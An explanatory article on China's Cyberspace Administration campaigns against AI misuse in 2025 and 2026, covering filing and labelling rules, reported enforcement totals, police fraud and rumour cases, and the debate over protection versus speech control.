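# China's enforcement campaigns against AI misuse

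## How the campaigns work and which AI rules they enforce

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's national internet regulator and censor. It writes rules on online content, data and AI services, decides which AI services may launch publicly, and penalises companies that break the rules. Since 2025 it has run nationwide campaigns against the misuse of AI. Their targets include fake news, cloned faces and voices, AI services that did not register with the state, and unlabelled synthetic pictures and videos. The campaigns are part of an older series called Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), in which the CAC cracks down on chosen kinds of online content and conduct for some weeks or months.

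The CAC's staff work under two names. The CAC is a state body that can issue binding rules and impose fines, and under its other name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it is the executive arm of a Chinese Communist Party commission. The State Council, China's cabinet, founded it in 2011 under an earlier name, and it gained its Party role in a 2014 reorganisation. Its director since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department. Announcements about the same campaign may appear under either name.

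The CAC first ran Qinglang in 2016 and has run it every year since 2020. Each year's series consists of special campaigns, each with a fixed length and a single theme. There were eight in 2021 and ten in 2024. Early themes included pornography, harm to minors, celebrity fan clubs, paid commenters and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for versions of its history that it rejects. AI misuse was added later, when officials and platforms already knew the routine well.

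### The course of a special campaign

Each year's campaigns start with a list of themes, which the CAC usually publishes between February and May. China Daily reported that on 21 February 2025 the CAC made AI misuse a central focus of that year's series, alongside influencers' misinformation, malicious marketing in short videos, rumours that damage businesses, and the protection of minors.

A separate notice then opens each campaign. These notices seem to go to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees, as did the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), which opened a two-month drive against hostile publicity about companies. The campaigns vary in length. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a drive around the 2026 Spring Festival, which targeted AI misuse among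 other things, was planned to last one month. The CAC planned three months for its 2025 campaign solely on AI and four months for the 2026 one, announced in Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

The notice of 30 April 2025 set the pattern for both AI campaigns. In the translation by China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025), it has two phases. The first dealt with tools and their makers, and the CAC listed six problems:

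- products without the required filing, "one-click undressing" functions, and cloning of faces or voices without consent;
- the sale of illegal face-swapping and voice tools, and lessons in using them;
- training data from illegal or false sources;
- weak security, such as missing content review;
- missing labels on synthetic content;
- unsafe answers on medicine and finance or to minors.

The second phase targeted what people did with the tools, under seven headings: rumours, false information, pornographic and vulgar content, impersonation, paid or automated posting, rule-breaking apps, and harm to minors. The rumour heading covered "malicious interpretations of major policies" as well as invented disasters. In 2026 the CAC kept the two phases and added "data poisoning", which means planting corrupted data for AI systems to absorb, and "digital swill", its name for low-grade AI output with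 muddled logic or distorted cultural stories.

Provincial and city regulators turn the notice into orders for the companies on their territory, with some freedom in how they do so. Beijing's office combined self-checks by platforms with routine patrols, technical screening and the checking of tips, according to the July 2026 CAC statement reprinted in ifeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). Guangdong's office used on-site supervision and summoned companies for talks. Zhejiang's office visited its main platforms one by one and gave each its own compliance advice, according to the September 2026 statement in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

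Platforms do most of the searching and deleting. They inspect themselves, tune their detection models, and enlarge their libraries of protected faces, voiceprints and known violations. App stores re-test apps already on sale. The public can send in reports through a national website and through special AI sections that the CAC and some provinces open for the campaign. These reports seem to be a minor source of cases. By 20 June 2025, Beijing's channel had dealt with 26, while platforms in Zhejiang alone had intercepted more than 25.5 million items and queries (Jiang 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*).

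At the end of a phase, the CAC publishes totals and example cases. The September 2026 statement sorts its examples into seven groups, with the account names partly masked. Accounts in one group advertised software for AI-managed accounts, which are social media accounts that a program runs as if it were a person. The totals count what the authorities and platforms "handled" (处置, *chuzhi*), which can mean anything from a warning or temporary muting to permanent closure. The CAC says only that the example accounts were handled "according to law and agreement" (依法依约). The agreement is the platform's contract with its user, so in at least some of these cases the company was probably applying its own terms of service, with no formal penalty from the state.

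### The regulator's tools

The CAC can take increasingly severe measures against companies. The mildest is a summons for talks (约谈, *yuetan*), at which officials tell a company's managers what to fix. The next is an order to correct the problem, followed by a formal warning, a fine, removal from the app stores, and closure of the site or service. The CAC can also refer a case to the police if the conduct may be a crime.

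The severity of the penalty depends largely on how a company responds. In the September 2026 statement, the CAC reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for AI services that refused to make corrections. Older figures, which cover internet regulation in general and predate the AI campaigns, show that harsher penalties were less common. In January 2022, the CAC announced that it had summoned 8,608 websites for talks, warned 6,767 and fined 512, or about one fine for every seventeen summonses. It had also removed 420 programs from app stores.

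### Filing and the rules of 2023

The AI campaigns are based on two sets of rules from 2023. The first is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. These provisions already required labels on such content, so the CAC could pursue missing labels in April 2025, four months before its more detailed labelling rules took effect. Services that edit a face or voice must also ensure that the person whose face or voice is edited gives separate consent.

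The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies jointly issued the second set of rules, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which has been in force since 15 August 2023. It governs generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a university or company that builds a model without offering it to the public.

AI services offered to the public must complete a filing (备案, *bei'an*) with the CAC. The procedure is closer to a licence than a simple registration, since the provider must go through a security assessment before launch. The provider must show, among other things, that the model declines certain questions about political ideology and criticism of the Party. Provincial offices carry out the assessments, and their rigour differs, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab. Services with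 "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" are subject to a separate filing for algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by 解, 任 and 周 for the law firm Han Kun.

Filing rules are practical for a campaign to enforce because an unfiled public service is illegal whatever it produces. An inspector can check an app store's catalogue against the register without judging any content. Both AI campaigns put filing in their first phase.

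### What a label is

The Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, set out who must mark AI-generated content. Their fourteen articles appear in English in *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The technical details are in national standard GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the prefix "GB" marks the standard as mandatory and that such standards have an authority close to that of law.

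An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. On pictures and video, it is a line of text at an edge or corner that must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with "generated" or "synthesised". The height of the letters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. A video must show the label on its opening frame, for at least two seconds at normal speed. Written text may carry a small "AI" mark instead, and audio may carry either a spoken notice or the Morse code rhythm for "AI" (short-long, short-short).

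An implicit label is data inside the file. The standard requires a metadata field with "AIGC" in its name. The field records whether the content is AI-generated, which company made it, which platform last distributed it, and a reference number from each. Invisible watermarks in the image or sound itself are optional.

All AI-generated files must carry implicit labels, but explicit labels are compulsory only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. OCPL notes that the rules do not clearly define confusion.

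### One video from generator to platform

Suppose someone uses a phone app to make a ten-second clip of a flood that never happened. Before the app could be downloaded, its provider had to complete the filing and submit material on how it labels content. The app store had to ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling documents.

When the app produces the clip, the provider must add both a visible label and a metadata label. The visible text must be at least 54 pixels high on an upright video 1,080 pixels wide. The provider writes the value 1, which means confirmed AI content, in the metadata, along with its own name and a unique number. If the user downloads the clip, the downloaded file must include the visible label.

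Users can lawfully get a copy without the explicit label by asking the provider. The provider may agree if its user agreement states the user's duty to label the content and if it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file.

The user then uploads the clip to a video platform. At this point the user must declare that AI made it and apply the platform's own label. Deleting, altering or hiding a label with malicious intent is forbidden to everyone, and so is supplying tools for the purpose. The platform, for its part, must read the file's metadata and sort the clip into one of three classes:

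| Class | What the platform has to go on | Notice beside the clip | Metadata value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | An implicit label in the file | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Declared | No implicit label, but the user's declaration | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

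In each case the platform adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. The standard allows only one such label per file, so a later platform replaces that entry with its own. An investigator can therefore use the file to identify the company that made the clip and the last platform that carried it, but not the platforms in between.

If the user strips the metadata, crops out the text and declares nothing, labelling depends on whether the platform detects the content. OCPL reads the Measures as a duty to detect actively. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau in charge of network technology, disagrees in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). He writes that the system does not make detection mandatory because of what platforms can technically do. The wording of Article 6 favours Yu's reading, since a platform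 must check metadata and label what it finds to be suspect, but there is no minimum success rate. Still, a platform would be taking a risk by relying on that reading alone, because the CAC's campaign notice of April 2025 listed platforms' failure to monitor and identify synthetic content among the problems to correct.

The Measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 13 assigns violations to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, which each handle them under other laws.

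### Which agency acts against whom

OCPL describes how these authorities have divided the work in practice. The CAC deals mainly with companies: AI providers that have not filed, apps and platforms that do not label, and sellers of label-removal services. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, deals mainly with individuals. Under its own campaign series, Jingwang (净网, "cleaning the web"), police warn, summon and punish people who use AI to make fake news. The National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, has a smaller role, acting against AI alterations of classic films and television series. It also hosts yearly contests for AI-made content.

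The maker of the flood clip would probably hear from the platform first, and from the police if the clip spread as a rumour. The CAC would raise any missing label with the app's provider or the platform.

The boundaries between agencies are loose, however. The 2023 deep synthesis provisions make the CAC responsible for coordination and let the police and telecoms authorities supervise within their own remits. The CAC's example cases for September 2026 include accounts that used AI to rewrite *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, which is close to the broadcasting regulator's remit. Many of the accounts the CAC reports having handled must also belong to private individuals.

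OCPL could not establish how the CAC refers cases to the police, and it cites research from within the MPS that found ambiguity where the two agencies' mandates overlap. The CAC's statements of July and September 2026 give totals for content, accounts and apps but not the number of cases sent to the police, so outsiders cannot tell how often a police investigation followed the loss of an account.

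## What the regulator says the 2025 and 2026 campaigns achieved

In both years, the CAC said its AI campaigns aimed to standardise AI services, promote the "healthy and orderly development" of the industry, and protect citizens' rights. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in an online tracker of technology rules, summarises the 2025 notice. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* provides a machine translation of the 2026 notice.

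### The official case

Some of the harms are hard to dispute. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports a sharp rise in scams in which criminals use cloned voices and swapped faces to pose as celebrities, executives and officials. Shops also lose money to customers who use AI to fake pictures of damaged goods and then demand compensation, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a letter to a member of the city's legislature. In an article for a Xinhua think tank, Fudan University researchers Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo make the broader claim that deepfakes are a major risk to public perceptions as well as to individual rights, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026).

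The CAC acts on tools and services first, which it calls governance at the source. One face-swapping app can make fakes for thousands of users, and removing it stops all of them at once, though they may find another app. If a platform instead deletes the fakes one at a time, the app keeps running, and victims may have paid a fraudster before anyone finds the video.

In the Shanghai letter, the market regulator admitted that detecting AI-made pictures is expensive and difficult, and that accuracy still needs to improve. Offenders get around detection with screenshots, photo editing and label-removal tools. If platforms often miss fakes, there is more reason to target the software that makes them. But people can run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no app store can remove them. The CAC seems to have noticed this gap, since it made open-source models a target in 2026.

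The argument about industry growth is that people who expect fraud will be slower to use AI, and that companies that pay for security assessments and content review lose out to competitors that skip both. This is plausible, but the CAC's published results can't be used to test it, because they are counts of products, posts and accounts and include no data on investment, adoption or public confidence.

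### The 2025 campaign

The first phase of the CAC's 2025 campaign targeted unregistered and obviously harmful products. According to China IP Law Update's translation, it also targeted registered chatbots that issued prescriptions or encouraged users to invest, and social platforms that did not know which outside AI services were posting automatic replies.

In the second phase, the CAC wanted platforms to act against people who used AI to pose as a victim's relatives, to "resurrect the dead" improperly, or to tell fortunes. It also listed "raising accounts", which means registering social media accounts in bulk and running them with software until they pass for real people. A writing tool could break the rules if it turned trending search topics into finished articles.

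On 20 June the CAC reported that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or rule-breaking information and handled more than 3,700 accounts, according to Jiang. The social media platform Weibo had processed over 4,800 pieces of content that advertised illegal AI products or taught people to use them. Jiangsu province had screened and blocked risky AI-related web domains, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Tianjin had begun to monitor the security of AI models. Zhejiang's regulator ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not gone through a security assessment, The Next Web reports.

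The CAC does not seem to have published any results for the second phase. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the campaign ends with the June report. The gap is serious because the second phase dealt with rumours, impersonation and pornography, the misuse that ordinary users were most likely to encounter.

### Did Shanghai supply most of the 2025 total?

Shanghai published figures about a week before the national ones. TechNode, a technology news site, reported on 12 June 2025 that the city's regulator had directed platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD to clean up AI misuse. The platforms had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and penalised more than 1,400 accounts. Only three services had been penalised for failing to register.

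If the national total includes all of Shanghai's cases, about 85% of the items, 77% of the products and 38% of the accounts came from the city. That would be strange for a national campaign, especially since Weibo, Kuaishou, Baidu and the owner of Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) are all headquartered in Beijing.

However, the local and national counts probably do not measure the same thing. The number of items and queries that Zhejiang's platforms alone intercepted in the same phase was over 26 times the national figure. The CAC must therefore have left most of Zhejiang's cases out of its total, perhaps because a blocked query never becomes a post. Shanghai's count may have a similar problem, since the market regulator's letter describes the 820,000 items as "intercepted and cleaned up".

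Shanghai may well account for most of the national figure for products, because the CAC counted agents as products. An "agent" in these reports can be a small chatbot character on a larger platform, so one platform could remove hundreds of them. Shanghai probably supplied a large minority of the accounts. The overlap between the Shanghai and national figures for posts is impossible to establish.

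In its April 2026 letter, the market regulator gave 820,000 items, 1,400 accounts and 2,700 agents as Shanghai's result for the 2025 campaign. These are the same numbers reported in June 2025, so either Shanghai never added up its second-phase results or the regulator reused an old total. The regulator also wrote that the work had "markedly reduced" rule-breaking AI information, but it gave no estimate of how much there was before or after.

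### The 2026 campaign

The CAC announced the second AI campaign on 30 April 2026, exactly a year after the first. The regulator had more rules to enforce by then, including the Labelling Measures. Rules on chatbots that imitate human personality followed on 15 July, during the campaign.

Data poisoning was the main addition to the first phase. The notice, as translated by GMT8 Press, covers tampering with training data, forging authoritative sources, and malicious "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web pages so that chatbots repeat them. A seller of a useless supplement could, for instance, plant invented test results on dozens of websites for chatbots to cite. The CAC held AI companies partly responsible, as their products often failed to cross-check sources or link to them.

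Other new targets were AI-assisted hacking, agents that steal account keys, and open-source communities that do not verify who uploads a model or dataset. The CAC also listed "deviations in value orientation" in how companies design and train their models, a category with no obvious connection to fraud. In the second phase, it added rewritten classics to its targets.

On 6 July, in a statement carried by Xinhua, the CAC said that authorities and platforms had handled more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts in the first phase, and removed more than 6 million items. They had also withdrawn over 1,300 AI goods from sale and taken down nine open-source datasets. On 2 September, in another statement carried by Xinhua, the CAC gave second-phase figures of more than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts, and 2,400 websites and apps. The September figures must exclude the first phase, since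 the item count is lower than July's. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) also lists the two sets separately.

Shanghai's share looks smaller this time. Its platforms removed more than 1.74 million posts and penalised over 4,200 accounts between late June and 28 July, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). Those figures equal about 31% of the items and 9% of the accounts in the national totals, although the national totals cover another five weeks.

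All the figures in the table are minimums or approximations.

| Phase | Date of report | AI products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 20 June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 | – |
| Shanghai only | 12 June 2025 | 2,700 (agents) | 820,000 | 1,400 | 3 unregistered services penalised |
| 2025, second phase | Apparently none | – | – | – | – |
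| 2026, first phase | 6 July 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 | 1,300 goods, 9 open-source datasets |
| 2026, second phase | 2 September 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | – |
| Shanghai only | 28 July 2026 | Not given | 1.74 million | 4,200 | – |

In September the CAC said it would review the campaign's results. It does not seem to have published a combined final report or opened another campaign solely on AI since. According to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), a separate four-month campaign to protect minors was already under way in July and also covers AI content. A violent AI cartoon aimed at children could fall under both campaigns, and nothing in the September statement rules out counting it twice.

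### What the totals count

English-language reports often make the results sound harsher than the Chinese originals do. For the accounts in the June 2025 total, Jiang wrote "handled", but CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) used "shut down" and MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) used "deactivated". A German report also used a harsher term a year later: the CAC's July 2026 statement uses *chuzhi* (handled) for the 26,000 accounts, but 王 (2026) wrote in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* that the authorities had blocked them.

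The CAC used the same loose word for the 14,000 products, so some of them may still be available after corrections. For accounts, it switched in September to a stronger verb, *chachu* (查处), "to investigate and penalise". Xinhua's English version, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), uses the neutral "taken action against". The CAC did not say how many accounts it or the platforms had closed in any phase.

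The 6 million items are just as mixed. Missing labels were one of seven targets in that phase, and the CAC published no breakdown, so the figure should not be read as a count of unlabelled AI videos. An advertisement for a voice-cloning tool breaks the rules even if a person wrote it. In the second phase, a violent or obscene AI video could count even if it was correctly labelled.

In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, the CAC reported action against four times as many products, six times as many items and seven times as many accounts as in the first phase of 2025. It reported after about 67 days in 2026 and 51 days in 2025, but the extra time explains little of the increase. There was probably more AI content to find in 2026, the CAC had added targets, and platforms had had another year to improve their detection. Any of these would have raised the totals, so the totals are weak evidence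 that either misuse or enforcement grew sixfold.

The number of products fell from 14,000 in the first phase of the 2026 campaign to 2,400 in the second, while the number of accounts nearly doubled, as one would expect when inspectors shift their focus from tools to the people using them.

### The example cases

The September statement has the most specific information about what the authorities objected to. The CAC sorted its examples into seven classes:

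- rewritten classics and digital swill, such as versions of famous novels with altered characters and lurid plots;
- false information, including invented disaster and rescue scenes, and digital presenters whose sales pitches misled older people;
- impersonation of public figures, with fake videos of them kissing or dancing suggestively;
- violent, frightening or vulgar images produced in bulk;
- harm to minors, including pictures of pregnant children and cartoons that show cruelty;
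- advertising for software that runs AI-managed accounts;
- websites and apps whose agents had obscene profiles or conversations.

Most of these would trouble regulators in many countries. The rewritten novels are the exception, since the CAC accused their makers of chasing clicks with tasteless content, not of deceiving anyone. None of the seven descriptions cites a missing label as the offence.

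The CAC chose the examples as a warning to others, so they may be more shocking than the typical case. The statement contains only 23 account names, roughly one for every 2,100 accounts penalised. Because the CAC masked the names, an outsider cannot look up an account to check what it posted or whether it still exists.

### What companies changed

Both 2026 statements also credit companies with improvements. Huawei added a check of filing and labelling to its app store's review of generative AI apps. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, short codes used to recognise copies of a known file. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, built a review model for several kinds of media and now double-checks conversations in which the user's intent changes partway through. MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. DeepSeek added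 software to detect anomalies as training data is collected and prepared, to guard against poisoning.

Douyin ran simulated attacks during the 2025 campaign, according to Digital Policy Alert. In September 2026 the CAC named it among ten platforms that had improved their detection models and introduced tools such as real-time face checks. The CAC described these measures for the group, so it is unclear which platforms took which measures. Together the ten platforms had published 46 notices about their enforcement.

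These claims come from the regulator and describe companies it supervises, which have a strong incentive to look cooperative. The CAC did not give detection rates from before and after the changes, or the number of posts wrongly blocked. Anyone can check the claim about Huawei by searching its store for AI apps missing from the public register, but only DeepSeek's staff can see whether its filter catches poisoned data.

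## Police cases and the dispute over protection and speech control

Under the CAC's measures, people can lose an account, an app or a business. The police can also detain people, and they mainly pursue the use of AI for fraud and rumours. Critics of the crackdown object mainly to the rumour cases.

### What counts as fraud and what counts as a rumour

The Beijing lawyer Meng Bo (2026) explains in *当“孙子”的脸可以伪造* that fraud requires an offender to intend to take someone's property and to invent facts that mislead the victim into handing it over. A cloned face only makes the lie more convincing. China has no separate offence of abusing deepfakes, so courts try AI fraud under the same article of the Criminal Law as any other fraud.

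Someone who makes the fake video but never handles the money can still be guilty. If he planned the fraud with the others, he is an accomplice. If he only supplied the tool, prosecutors may charge him with assisting online crime if they can show he knew what it was for. They can infer this from the price he charged or his messages, even if he denies it.

Under Article 29 of the revised Public Security Administration Punishments Law, in force since 1 January 2026, police can punish anyone who deliberately spreads rumours, falsely reports a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency, or deliberately disturbs public order in some other way, even if nobody lost money. The revision added "deliberately" before "spreads rumours" and doubled the maximum fine from 500 yuan (about US$70) to 1,000 yuan. Huanqiu's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量* (2025) quotes the older wording.

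The crime of spreading false information, in Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law, is narrower. It covers only false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. The accused must have invented the information or known that it was false, and it must have seriously disturbed social order. The article does not cover a made-up story about exam results. Prosecutors can also use the much vaguer offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which carries up to five years in prison in ordinary cases.

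Other articles may apply when a falsehood harms a particular person or the offender poses as an official. In the table, any fine listed after "and" is optional.

| Conduct | Police penalty without a trial | Prison term under the Criminal Law |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Article 58: 5–10 days' detention or up to 2,000 yuan; in serious cases 10–15 days and up to 3,000 yuan | Article 266: up to 3 years; 3–10 years for large sums; 10 years to life for very large sums |
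| Rumour | Article 29: 5–10 days and up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases up to 5 days or up to 1,000 yuan | Article 291-1: up to 3 years; 3–7 years if the consequences are serious |
| Defamation | Article 50: up to 5 days or up to 1,000 yuan; in serious cases 5–10 days and up to 1,000 yuan | Article 246: up to 3 years |
| Posing as an official to deceive | Article 62: 10–15 days and up to 1,000 yuan; in minor cases 5–10 days | Article 279: up to 3 years; 3–10 years in serious cases |

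Fraud becomes a crime at somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan, depending on the province. The highest band starts at 500,000 yuan.

### Fraud cases

In a well-known case from April 2023, a businessman sent 4.3 million yuan to a video caller who looked and sounded like a friend and had asked for the money. Police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, said the caller had used AI to swap faces, and they recovered most of the money.

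In more recent cases, gangs used AI for only part of the fraud. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court described a gang with a leader abroad. An accomplice in China visited old people who lived alone and placed a phone call on which they heard a grandson's cloned voice. Three victims lost 60,000 yuan in total, according to Huxiu's *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (2026). In a case that Shanghai prosecutors handled in 2025, another gang attracted people with AI-generated videos of women and won their trust with forged medical records. Fifteen victims lost more than 1.71 million yuan within a year, and a court sentenced the ringleader.

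Other offenders use AI to pass automated identity checks. A student named Wu bought access to a tool that turned still photographs into moving faces good enough to pass a bank payment platform's check. Fraud gangs sent him their victims' details. A court sentenced him over the theft of more than 50,000 yuan, according to 央视网's *大学生用AI人脸伪造视频盗刷超5万元 被判刑* (2026). Police near Qingdao found a larger operation using the same technique, and they arrested 14 suspects and seized more than 50,000 synthetic face videos. The group had used the videos to register social media accounts in other people's names and had sold over 80,000 accounts, many to advertisers of foreign gambling and pornography sites. By June 2026 the case was with prosecutors, Xinhua reported.

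How much fraud involves AI is unknown, and the police ministry does not seem to publish a figure. Huxiu repeats a ministry count of more than 300 face-swap frauds solved by September 2026, involving over 500 million yuan. That is about 1.7 million yuan per case, or 28 times the total loss in the cloned-voice case, so the ministry probably left out many small frauds or counted all of a gang's victims as one case. At a July 2026 briefing, covered in Science and Technology Daily's *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026), a senior police official listed fraud among the main AI crimes but gave no figure for it.

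Market regulators deal with companies that use fake celebrities to sell things. In October 2025 Beijing's regulator announced its first such case, summarised in the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). A company had used AI to alter videos of well-known state television hosts and added its own voice-over, so that the hosts seemed to recommend an ordinary food as medicine. The regulator penalised it under the Advertising Law. The national regulator fined another company 200,000 yuan for imitating a famous host, and a third 1.2 million yuan for inventing the "inheritors" of an ancient remedy. These fines are far larger than those the police can impose on an individual for a minor fraud.

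### Rumour cases

In 2023 police in Gansu province arrested a man they said had used ChatGPT to write a false report of a fatal train crash and posted it through many accounts to earn money from clicks. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people shared an AI picture of a child under rubble as if it were a photograph, although the child had six fingers on one hand. The next month, users posted AI pictures of collapsed houses after an earthquake in Kuqa, Xinjiang, and others faked fires at schools in three provinces, according to *利用AI造谣扰乱视听 联动整治维护网络清朗* (2025), a monthly review by the state's rumour-refuting platform.

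Police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of 2026 and took action against over 190 people, the ministry said at its July briefing. It publishes some cases in themed lists, and the list for 10 August had 15 cases about floods and typhoons. A man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices, and a user in Qingyuan invented notices closing schools and businesses. Two others made clips about a courier who supposedly still had to complete ten orders during a typhoon. All of them received administrative penalties, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026).

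Eight days later the ministry published 14 cases of rumours about businesses, several of which involved AI. A man in Henan posted a fake video of a car crash, and another in Guangxi made fake videos of a crash and of a company's head to attract followers. A man in Jiangsu instead claimed that AI had generated a company's genuine video of a car drifting. Police said he also made up a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a street cleaner. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that most of the 14 cases ended in administrative penalties and one person faced criminal charges.

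The ministry's list of 24 November, which Xinhua carried, contains ten AI rumour cases from 2026. Police imposed administrative penalties in seven and took "criminal compulsory measures" in the other three. This term covers restrictions on a suspect before trial, from bail to arrest. One of the three suspects had invented the collapse of a glass bridge at the Zhangjiajie canyon, another had invented a flood at a night market in Guangzhou, and the third had posted AI pictures and videos of himself in police uniform.

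The uniform case does not seem more serious than some that were treated more lightly. A user who invented a norovirus outbreak in four provinces, claiming that schools had closed and children were vomiting, received only an administrative penalty, although false epidemics are one of the four subjects named in Article 291-1. The police may have had good reasons, such as the number of viewers or a suspect's earlier offences, but the ministry published neither.

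### The case for protection

Many of these fakes have identifiable victims, such as a grandmother who lost her savings, a television host who appears to endorse a false cure, and a carmaker that has to explain a crash that never happened. These victims would get little help if the authorities waited for each of them to find an anonymous account holder and sue.

The argument is stronger in disasters, when people have minutes to decide whether to leave home or fetch a child from school, and a forged notice can send them the wrong way before a correction reaches them. Global Times reports that the Shenzhen man's altered notices affected relief work, though it does not explain how. Even a fake that misleads nobody may take up rescuers' time if they have to check it.

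Most of the makers do not seem to be expressing an opinion either. According to the police, nine of the ten November cases involved people seeking followers, traffic or sales, and the tenth involved a fan who forged a performer's post out of frustration. If someone invents a bridge collapse for clicks, banning the video does not suppress an opinion.

Penalties can also be light. Police in Yunnan fined a man 300 yuan in October 2025 for posting that an earthquake had killed four people, Huanqiu reported. He had not used AI, but the same article of the law covered his post, and the police took his cooperation into account.

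### The critics' case

The main objection is that the police decide what is false. In an administrative case, they investigate the post, declare it a rumour, and order the detention. The accused may answer the allegations before the decision and may later ask for a review or sue. But the law guarantees most adults a prior hearing only for heavier measures, such as a fine of at least 4,000 yuan or the loss of a licence. Someone facing ten days in detention for a rumour gets a hearing only if the police consider it necessary, and will probably have served the ten days before a court looks at the case. The Ministry of Public Security was also the law's principal drafter, according to the page *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature.

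The police are sometimes an injured party in the cases they handle. In June 2026 they punished a man in Guangxi who had used AI to make interviews with fake officers for promotional videos. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) cites damage to police credibility as one reason. Preventing fraud is another justification, since fraudsters often pose as officers, but the report does not mention anyone who lost money to him.

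Neither law defines "rumour". Human Rights Watch objected to this when Article 291-1 took effect in November 2015, and warned that the article could catch people who merely share "information that departs from the official version of events". The article limits the crime to false information on four subjects, but this protects people only if someone independent of the authorities can establish what is false. That is hardest when officials want to hide a disaster they caused.

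Some Chinese legal scholarship also calls for restraint. *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案* argues that a rumour should not be a crime if it causes no disorder offline, and that people who pass one on should be liable only if they actually knew it was false. In their case lists, police often assert "public panic" without saying what anyone did in response, so it is unclear how many of the cases would meet the disorder standard.

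Critics also object to how much the authorities count as harmful. On 22 September 2025, the CAC began a two-month Qinglang campaign against content that "maliciously" stirs up negative emotions. According to Bird & Bird, its targets included invented emergencies and online abuse, but also excessive pessimism, such as the view that effort is useless. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* reports that within a week, platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each. One had talked about class and consumption, and another sold expensive advice on university admission. Bloggers who filmed their frugal lives without regular jobs had disappeared a few weeks earlier.

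This campaign had little to do with AI, beyond a reference to AI-rendered violence. It matters because the CAC also runs the AI campaigns, and here it acted against moods and opinions that can't be true or false. Its 2025 AI notice had already listed "malicious interpretations of major policies" as rumours. A defender could fairly reply that one agency can have several aims, and that removing a voice-cloning app is just as useful even if the agency also dislikes pessimistic bloggers. But that argument doesn't justify the clause on policy interpretations.

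Enforcement may also favour some fakes over others. *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, observes that AI clips mocking foreign rivals circulate without much trouble, while political dissent of any kind is rare. Examples include clips of frustrated applicants for American work visas, overweight American factory workers, and US soldiers arresting Venezuela's president in what looks like live footage. The rumour law could explain part of the difference, because a joke about American factories is unlikely to cause panic in China. ChinaTalk's evidence comes from one writer's browsing and doesn't include a count of what platforms removed. Dissent could be rare because censors delete it, because Chinese models refuse to make it, or because users don't dare to post it.

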